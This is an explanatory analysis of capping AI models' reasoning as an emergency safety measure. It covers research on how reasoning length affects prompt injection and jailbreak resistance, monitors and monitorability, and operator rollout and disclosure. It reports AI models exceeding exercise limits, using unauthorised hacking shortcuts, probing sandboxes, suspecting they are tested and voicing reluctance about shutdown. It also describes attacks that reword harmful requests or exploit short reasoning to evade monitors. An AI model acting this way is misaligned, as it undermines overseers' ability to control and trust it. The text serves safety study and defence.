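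A model may need very little reasoning to handle some requests safely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deliberative alignment outperformed earlier safety training, but also cites experiments in which models trained on simple reasoning became comparably safe. A moderately capped model might therefore still refuse plainly harmful requests. Requests designed to mislead the model are harder to handle safely.

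### OpenAI's experiments with manipulation

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) reports how the amount of reasoning affected attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. An attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply the correct answer by seven. As the model reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page that the model was using to look up a fact.

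With very little reasoning, however, the multiply-by-seven attack also tended to fail, apparently because the model could not follow the attacker's pattern. As reasoning decreased, the attack's success rate therefore rose at first and then fell. A very tight cap may block some complicated manipulations, but it would not help against an attacker who only wants the model to write "42".

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried those prompts at the other four.

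| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The model was easiest to manipulate at the lowest reasoning level, where testers needed half as many attempts on average as at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, and levels 2 to 4 barely differ, so the table does not reliably show how much resistance the model loses with each step down.

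More reasoning did not help when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker that learned from each refusal soon got useful answers at every reasoning level, often by rewording a harmful request until it sounded innocent. Zaremba and colleagues point out that answering the reworded request often broke no rule. They say a model must tell instructions from other text, have clear rules, know those rules and apply them to new cases. Their results concern only the last of these, so a cap mainly risks weakening a model's ability to apply rules it already knows.

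Researchers have also tested a "think less" attack, which tries to make the model cut its reasoning short. An operator can normally watch for unusually short chains of thought as a sign of this attack. Under a cap, every chain of thought is short, so the attacker no longer needs the attack and the operator can no longer use length to spot it.

### Which defences depend on reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the idea on 12 open-weight models with enforced thinking budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. At the low end, their method is the same hard limit that an operator might impose. They tested three kinds of attack, with different results:

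| Attack | Model | Resisted with 100 tokens | Resisted with 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in other text) | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Attempts to extract a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Direct harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

For QwQ-32B, cutting the reasoning budget from 16,000 tokens to 100 would raise the share of prompt injections that succeed from about a quarter to about two thirds. The prompts in this test told the model not to follow instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped it notice and obey this rule. Refusing a direct request for something harmful seems to need less reasoning.

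These figures assume that the attacker sees only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues counted unsafe or secret text in the reasoning itself, longer reasoning was worse. On prompt injection, a 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. They explain this with a simple formula. If every token has at least a chance p of being unsafe, then over L tokens:

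chance of at least one unsafe token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each reasoning token has an independent 0.0001 probability of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A service that shows users the model's full reasoning could therefore leak fewer secrets under a cap, even as its final answers become easier to manipulate. Unsafe text in the reasoning is not always harmful, because a model may write out an injected instruction and then reject it.

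How much a cap weakens a model's resistance to attacks may also depend on how well the developer has trained the model to resist them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning increases resistance most in models that are already fairly robust, and proposes that reasoning helps more when an attack resembles the model's training data. If so, a cap would reduce resistance more in a well-defended model than in a poorly defended one.

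### Thinking on and off in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a newer comparison. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Claude models working as coding agents, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It repeated the test with Anthropic's probes, which check the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

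| Model | Thinking | Successful attempts | Successful attempts with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 3.61% | 0.42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.30% | 0.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.15% | 0.20% |

Turning thinking off made successful attacks on Opus 5 about a third more common. For Sonnet 5, it raised or lowered the success rate depending on whether the probes were running. With thinking off, the success rate was 0.15% without the probes and 0.20% with them. Adding a filter should not raise the rate, so differences this small are probably noise.

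For Opus 5, the probes reduced successful attacks by over 85% in both thinking modes, a much larger effect than changing the thinking setting had. A reasoning cap does not weaken a filter that runs outside the model, so shortening the model's reasoning reduces safety less when the operator has good filters.

Published safety scores can hide the effect of reasoning. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 refused 93.75% of harmful computer-use tasks, but this figure averages runs with and without thinking. The model could have refused 97.5% with thinking and 90% without, for example, so an operator considering a cap needs the two figures separately.

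Reasoning also affects factual errors, though more of it doesn't always reduce them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported a factual mistake, and Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. Astra may therefore depend less on long reasoning to get facts right, but the comparison doesn't show how many more errors either model makes when an operator lowers its effort. Zhao, Hooi and Ng found that high effort can make a model guess when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

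### When longer reasoning makes a model worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer. One type of question mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the questions with probabilities and to about 80% on those with code.

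In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but with longer reasoning Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers a wider set of methods and similarly concludes that length alone does not improve reasoning, and that it may amplify mistakes when there is no reliable way to judge the results.

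A cap would not fix all of these errors. In some tests, Gema and colleagues did not request a particular reasoning length. They took five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning. A model may reason for longer on questions it would get wrong anyway, and stopping it early would not help with those. On logic puzzles, accuracy clearly fell with length in these tests, but the trends were mixed when the researchers requested different budgets. Opus 4's accuracy on the counting questions fell in both setups, so longer reasoning probably caused some of that drop.

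They also gave models 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to safety. One set is about whether the model is okay with its developer unplugging it in favour of a better assistant. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed between 71% and 72% for DeepSeek R1.

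With thinking off, Sonnet 4 tended to write that it had no feelings about being shut down. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop, while doubting whether the feeling was real. A cap would probably make such expressions of reluctance rarer. But they come from answers to multiple-choice questions, so they do not show that a capped agent would resist shutdown less often.

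On most of the other safety questions, the trends were flat or noisy. On some questions about accepting correction, several models gave worse answers as soon as they reasoned at all, and more reasoning made little further difference. For those models, lowering the budget from 16,000 tokens to 1,000 would change their answers little, while setting it to zero might change them noticeably.

### Does lower effort mean less rule-breaking?

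OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include several in which breaking a rule is the only way to finish a task, or a tempting one. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, the models faced extremely hard hacking exercises with an unauthorised shortcut available. Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. These results are all from maximum effort, so they show that two models can behave very differently at the same effort level, but not how either would behave under a cap.

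A cap could make cheating more or less common. Suppose an agent needs 20 million tokens to solve a problem honestly and 5 million to cheat. A cap of 10 million leaves cheating as the only way to succeed, while a cap of 2 million rules out both. Anthropic has found that models sometimes look for holes in their sandbox, the closed environment in which they work, when a task is impossible without leaving it. A cap could create more of these situations by making more tasks impossible.

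Thinking about a rule also does not guarantee that a model follows it. AISI tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its chain of thought what the exercise allowed, but often exceeded those limits anyway. Longer reasoning can help a model recall a rule, but it can also lead the model to justify breaking it.

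Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to attack targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its app improved how Fable 5.1's underlying model handled harmful requests. An operator imposing a cap could therefore put the most important rules in the system prompt, which uses no thinking tokens. The model would still have to apply them with less reasoning, so this needs testing too.

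Tests at high effort can also be unreliable, because the model may suspect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max. Good behaviour in those samples is weaker evidence, because the model may act differently when it believes the situation is real. Fewer mentions at low effort would not show that the model suspected a test less often, since a shorter chain of thought has less room for them.

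### Less text for overseers to read

Many developers use a second model as a monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning and actions and flags suspicious behaviour. OpenAI's system card uses a set of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by its researchers, to measure how well this works. A model performs a task, and the monitor answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The score rewards a monitor for catching misbehaviour and for not raising false alarms:

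score = share of misbehaviour caught × share of acceptable behaviour cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of acceptable runs scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). If shorter reasoning lowers the share caught to 50%, the score falls to 0.45. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no acceptable runs.

In these tests, monitors generally did better when the model wrote a longer chain of thought, and much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter and less informative. The difference was largest at medium effort.

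A reasoning cap of zero leaves a monitor with only the model's actions and visible answers. This matters most for misbehaviour that leaves no obvious trace. If an agent deletes a database, its actions are enough to raise an alarm, but if it does poor work on a safety test, a monitor may need to read its reasoning to tell whether the failure was deliberate.

This gives operators a reason to consider a smaller model at high effort instead of a larger one at low effort. The two may be equally capable, as with Luna and the larger Sol in the GPT-5.6 family. Luna needs more tokens for similar results, so a monitor would have more to read. But Luna is a different model with its own weaknesses, so the operator would have to test it separately.

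How reasoning is capped may also matter. A hard limit cuts off the end of the chain of thought but leaves the earlier text unchanged. Effort levels are set through training, and that training can affect how the model writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training can put pressure on the chain of thought even when the reward does not score it directly. Token penalties could create such pressure, because a model can reduce them by leaving things out.

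### What to retest before using a cap

For any agent that reads web pages, emails or other people's files, the operator should test prompt injection first, because the evidence that less reasoning weakens safety is strongest there. The test should use an attacker that adapts to the capped model, since a fixed list of old attacks could miss weaknesses that appear only at low effort. The operator should also test whether the model still protects secrets in its prompt and refuses disguised harmful requests. Direct harmful requests need testing too, but the results so far give less reason to expect a change.

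The operator should measure how much known misbehaviour monitors catch at the capped setting. It should also give agents tasks that the cap makes impossible, and record whether they stop, break a rule or falsely report that they have finished. To measure factual accuracy, it should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess separately.

Each test needs to actually run at the capped setting. Gray Swan found that its earlier "without thinking" runs on Claude 5 models had used adaptive thinking, because the service now turned thinking on by default. Checking the number of thinking tokens in each run would catch this kind of mistake.

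Operators need a large test to detect whether a cap changes how often a model fails in rare ways. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks, giving Astra the original conversation up to the last turn and simulating the tools it used from there. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or 0.063%. An operator could replay tasks in the same way on one model with and without a cap. If the cap doubled the rate, a test of 1,000 tasks would produce about 1.3 flags on average instead of 0.6, too small a difference to notice. With all 54,218 tasks, the number would rise from 34 to about 68. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought may miss more cases under the cap, so people should also check a sample of the runs it did not flag.

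## How a cap would be run in a live service

An operator can impose a cap quickly only if it has already decided who may impose it, whom it covers and which level to use. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) proposes a plan for restricting an AI model that turns out to be dangerous after release, with stages for preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. The plan predates reasoning models and does not mention reasoning caps, but most of its steps would suit a cap.

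### Who decides, and whom the cap covers

The plan recommends making one group responsible for the process, such as a company's security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks around the clock. In one example, a company has raised the number of prompts customers may send each hour, which makes agents much more useful. Journalists then find people using those agents to destabilise a small country's government. The head of the security team calls an emergency meeting, and the company brings back an hourly limit, exempting customers it had listed in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other restrictions.

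A reasoning cap could follow the same course. The operator should write down beforehand what evidence would trigger it, such as proof that someone has used the model to break into a company network. Software can impose the cap automatically when harm would spread too fast for people to respond, but people also need the power to impose it in response to signs that nobody anticipated.

*Deployment Corrections* also suggests sharing that power, and cites the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to call for a pause. This would work well for a reasoning cap, because capping a model unnecessarily does less damage than shutting it down unnecessarily. An operator might let any engineer on duty impose a cap at once and require a senior manager to confirm it within a day.

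Exempting some customers from a cap is risky because attackers could break into their accounts. In another of the plan's examples, a company considers keeping its most trusted customers online during an attack but decides against it for this reason. An operator could reduce the risk by, for example, exempting only the application that a hospital depends on and capping all other requests from the hospital's account.

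The cap also has to cover every route to the model, because an attacker could use any route left uncapped. These routes include the operator's own apps, its service for developers and any cloud companies that resell access. *Deployment Corrections* recommends that contracts with customers allow such restrictions, so that the operator does not have to negotiate during an emergency.

### Sending out the setting and locking it

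Anthropic already sells businesses something close to a lockable cap for controlling their own staff's use. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains that administrators on its Enterprise plan can set a maximum effort level for each model and each role in the organisation. If an employee asks for a higher level, Claude Code runs the request at the maximum. Changes to which models staff may use apply to new requests within about a minute. Anthropic delivers effort limits together with those restrictions, so a cap could probably take effect about as fast.

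These limits have gaps that hardly matter for saving money but would matter in an emergency. They do not apply to service keys, which belong to an organisation rather than a person. An employee with several roles gets the loosest cap among those roles. Each limit covers only one model, so a user may be able to regain higher reasoning levels by switching models.

A second control, the maxEffortLevel setting, closes some of these gaps. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, Claude Code checks this setting before it sends each request. If several caps are set, the lowest one applies, and no command or personal setting can raise it. The setting works even when the customer reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. However, only Claude Code enforces it, so a person can avoid it by sending requests with another program. Versions of Claude Code older than 2.1.267 do not support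 it. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, settings that a company installs on its employees' devices do not reach sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud.

An operator's emergency cap therefore belongs on the servers that run the model, because every request has to pass through them. The server could reject requests above the cap, but this would break software that is always set to high effort. It could instead lower the effort level to the cap, as Claude Code does, which keeps the software running but may leave its owner unaware of the change. Lowering the level and returning both the requested and applied levels with each response would avoid both problems.

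Operators also have rate limits, which restrict how much a customer can use per minute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI models while they run, describes rate limiting as a way to throttle capability. Rate limits are a poor substitute for a cap on a task's total tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic's limits ranged from 30,000 input tokens per minute for its lowest tier of developers to as many as 10 million for its highest. A complete takeover in AISI's test The Last Ones took at least 30 million tokens. If all 30 million counted as input, a customer on the lowest tier could use them in under 17 hours, and one on the highest tier in three minutes.

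### Checking the effect and lifting the cap

The quickest way to check that the cap is working is to see whether thinking tokens have fallen since it was applied. Anthropic and OpenAI already report the count for each response. If some requests still use far more thinking tokens than is normal at the capped level, the operator may have left a route to the model uncapped.

A model that uses fewer thinking tokens may still be as dangerous, because it can reason in its visible answer or try again. The operator also needs to run the dangerous task through the public service, from an ordinary account, with as many attempts as a customer could make. Testing a private, capped copy could miss a mistake in how the live service applies the cap.

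When an operator imposes a cap, it should also set the conditions for lifting it. In *Deployment Corrections*, the fictional companies test their fix, possibly with outside experts, before they restore full service. An operator could then restore full reasoning for a small share of accounts and watch for the original problem. A fixed review date keeps a temporary cap from becoming permanent through neglect, and it is safer than a fixed expiry date, which might arrive before the fix is ready.

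### What happened when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's effort

The closest thing to a real trial was a change Anthropic made to Claude Code for reasons unrelated to safety. The company launched Opus 4.6 there in February 2026 with high effort as the default, and some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on 4 March.

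Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium effort. On 7 April, after 34 days, Anthropic restored the old default and called the change the wrong tradeoff.

The episode shows that an operator can lower a model's effort across a popular product and restore it later without changing the model's weights. It does not show how long either change took to reach everyone, and it is weak evidence of how well users would tolerate a cap. Most users kept the lower setting, perhaps because they didn't mind it or never noticed, while a vocal group objected strongly enough that Anthropic reversed it. Nolan reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic had told users about the change in a pop-up, but many complained that the company had not drawn attention to it.

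Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of the program reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes this partly to staff using different versions of the program from the public and partly to a narrow set of tests. An operator could have the same trouble telling whether a cap is working, which is a good reason to measure the model's performance on specific dangerous tasks instead of waiting for reports.

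Two software faults make the complaints harder to interpret:

| Change | Start | End | Overlap with lower default effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered to medium | 4 March | 7 April | – |
| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 12 days |
| Instruction to write shorter messages, which made coding worse | 16 April | 20 April | None |

For the first three weeks, the effort change was the only one of the three in force, so it may well explain many of the early complaints. But Anthropic had also introduced adaptive thinking in February.

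Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun reading less of the surrounding code before editing files. This fits Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, which says that at lower effort the model reads fewer files and checks its work less. However, the shift began in late February, before the default changed. Cherny replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning. A Microsoft researcher also complained of sloppy work at max effort, which the lower default cannot explain.

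The change differed from an emergency cap mainly in that Claude Code users could raise the effort level again and developers who called the models directly were not affected. A criminal could have restored full reasoning with one command. Anthropic also did not report whether the change affected hacking or other dangerous uses. The case is therefore evidence about how to run such a change, but not about how much protection a cap offers.

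Anthropic responded to the episode by promising broader tests, gradual rollouts and a waiting period for changes that might make its models less capable. An operator has no time for those steps in an emergency, so it would have to go through them when it releases each model and keep the tested cap ready.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The Claude Code change affected a whole product, but the limits Anthropic placed on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 covered only requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic did not tell users when these limits applied.

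Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original description from Anthropic's system card. The company could rewrite the prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or use a version of the model with a small amount of extra training. None of these methods involved the effort setting. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

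The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The share would be smaller if they were heavier users than average, which they may well have been. Even so, a cap that affects few requests across the whole service can cause a serious loss for a few customers.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company apologised and warned that users might see more false alarms while it improved the new version. Flagged requests then went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and users could see the switch. Developers who called the model directly got a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for another model to take over.

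### Should an operator tell users?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's defence of the hidden limits. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the warning disappears, so making it robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard could cover a narrower set of requests, which let it release the model sooner with very few false alarms.

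This argument is somewhat convincing. Without a warning, an attacker has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the safeguard is active. That is hard for open-ended research, where a mediocre answer may be the best the model can do, but easier for hacking, where the attacker can see that an exploit has failed and try the same task with another model.

Many researchers objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

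Secrecy also causes practical harm. If a security team asks a secretly weakened model to check its software and the model finds no flaws, the team may conclude that the software is safe. A researcher who tests the model may publish scores that are too low. Users who do not know that the operator has flagged their requests cannot report that a request was wrongly flagged, so the operator has less information for correcting such mistakes. The danger is greater in automated work, where a drop in quality can go unnoticed until three tasks later, according to one user quoted by InfoQ.

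A reasoning cap would be especially hard to keep secret. Developers can see the number of thinking tokens on their bills, and a sudden fall across many accounts would reveal the cap. To hide it, the operator would have to falsify its usage records, which is a much more serious deception than not disclosing the cap.

The operator should therefore announce that a cap exists, when it began and which products it covers. It can keep the details of its classifier secret and delay explaining the exact danger if the explanation would help attackers. It should also say in advance that it may impose caps. In its post about Claude Code, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. A company that has made such a promise needs to explain the exception before it imposes a cap.

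### A cap or a weaker model

The fallback that replaced the hidden limits is the main alternative to a cap, and Anthropic already uses it for other dangerous subjects. If a classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the request runs again on Opus 5 if it concerns biology and on the older Opus 4.8 if it concerns hacking. The company can thus choose a replacement for each kind of danger. The table compares this approach with a cap:

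| | Reasoning cap | Switch to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast if the operator has already tested a level | Fast if the weaker model is running and has spare capacity |
| Predictability | Lower, because users may recover capability through retries, tools or visible reasoning | Higher, because the operator has test results and experience from real use |
| Testing | Dangerous tasks and safeguards, at the capped level of every new model | Mostly complete, though newer agent software may call for fresh tests |
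| Computing cost | Usually lower per request | Extra hardware for the second model, and the cost of rereading the conversation |

The strongest reason to prefer a weaker model to a capped one is that it is more predictable. Months of public use are better evidence of what a model can do than a few days of testing a new one at low effort. Users can also retry with the weaker model or give it tools, but earlier users could already do this, so the operator has seen much of what it achieves. The operator would also have to repeat its safety tests on the capped model, since shorter reasoning can make it easier to manipulate.

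A cap is cheaper than switching to an older model, particularly when it has to cover everyone. An operator that moved all of its traffic to an older model would need enough hardware set up to run that model for every customer, while a cap would free some of the hardware already in use. Switching models in the middle of a task also takes more computation, because the new model cannot use the old one's cached input and has to read the whole conversation again. Cherny gave the example of a 900,000-token conversation that was no longer cached, in which the next message alone used a significant part of the user's allowance.

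An operator can also apply both measures by accident. In Claude Code, a session that falls back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 keeps its effort level. Opus 5.5 normally runs at medium and Opus 4.8 at high, so the user gets an older model that also reasons less than usual. This may be a useful safeguard, but the operator should test Opus 4.8 at medium effort, because results at high effort do not apply to it.

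When a classifier can recognise the danger, switching flagged requests to a well-tested older model is usually better than a cap. A cap is more useful when the operator does not yet know which requests are dangerous, or has no suitable older model ready. In those cases, the operator can cap the whole service within hours, then replace the cap with a narrower measure once it understands the problem.

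### Models the operator does not control

Neither measure affects models that other companies run, or copies that people run from downloaded weights. An attacker who finds one service capped can move to another that offers a similar model.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* predicts that open-weight models will matter less if the best results require heavy spending on computing each time a model runs, because people who download the weights have to pay for it themselves. The hacking results weaken this argument. Even AISI's longest runs with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost little more than a dollar each, so cost will not stop an attacker from using such a model, though its lower ability on the hardest attacks may. A cap therefore protects most when the capped model can do something dangerous that no freely available model can, and it becomes less useful as open models catch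 up.

A company can warn other providers. *Deployment Corrections* recommends that developers share information about threats and set up secure channels in advance. If several companies' models have the same dangerous ability, the companies could cap them at about the same time. Each company would also be less afraid of losing customers to a rival that did nothing.

Governments cannot rely on a company to restrain itself. Ansari finds that working commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 methods in the survey, but these methods are ready only if the company cooperates and users have limited skills. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

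### Plans and laws that mention inference

*Deployment Corrections* lists restrictions similar to a reasoning cap, but does not include limiting how much a model reasons. An operator could limit the number of prompts, reduce how much text a model can consider at once, reset conversations after a certain length, or stop an agent from setting itself new goals. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the same broad categories without adding one for reasoning. Ansari's 20 methods include counting reasoning tokens and limiting how many requests a customer may send, but not capping reasoning.

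Government rules have focused on training. Ansari compares the training thresholds in the EU AI Act, a 2023 US executive order (since revoked), and the UK's emerging code of practice. None of the three imposes obligations on inference. The comparison leaves out the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and US state AI laws, so it does not show whether those include inference limits.

Company plans are also general on this point. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 lists protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and "rapid-response options for jailbreaks" (ways to react quickly when someone gets around the safeguards). A reasoning cap could be one of those options, but Anthropic does not name it. These works cover no plan or rule adopted by a company or government that names a reasoning cap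 as an emergency measure.

Caparelli Piochi argues that this is part of a wider problem. Both the EU AI Act and the safety policies of leading developers assume that training mostly determines what a model can do. The paper identifies three resulting gaps. A developer can keep training below a legal threshold and make up for the lost capability with more inference. Safety tests at one reasoning budget may miss what the model can do with a larger one. And when a company hides the model's reasoning, regulators cannot inspect how the model reached a decision.

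Testing a model only with full reasoning is also inadequate, because the results do not show how dangerous the model remains under a cap or whether it still resists manipulation. A rule based only on training compute would treat the capped and uncapped versions as identical, so a company would gain nothing under that rule by preparing a cap.

Research on the subject is new. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found no comprehensive framework for governing inference, and Ansari tries to provide one in a September survey.

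Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, who studied the question on a fellowship at MIRI, argues that training thresholds remain useful. In the benchmark results Ruiloba Portilla analysed, models trained with more compute score higher at any given token budget, and extra tokens eventually stop helping. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference to perform as well, in line with an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson. In an example from a graduate-level science test, the factor is smaller, at about 14 (1.6 million tokens against 111,300).

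Both positions are compatible with rules about inference. A regulator can use training compute to decide which models deserve attention, while the reasoning budget affects what those models can do in use. The regulator could require companies to test each powerful model at its largest budget and at one emergency cap, and report both results before release. The company would then know in advance whether the cap makes enough difference to be worth using.
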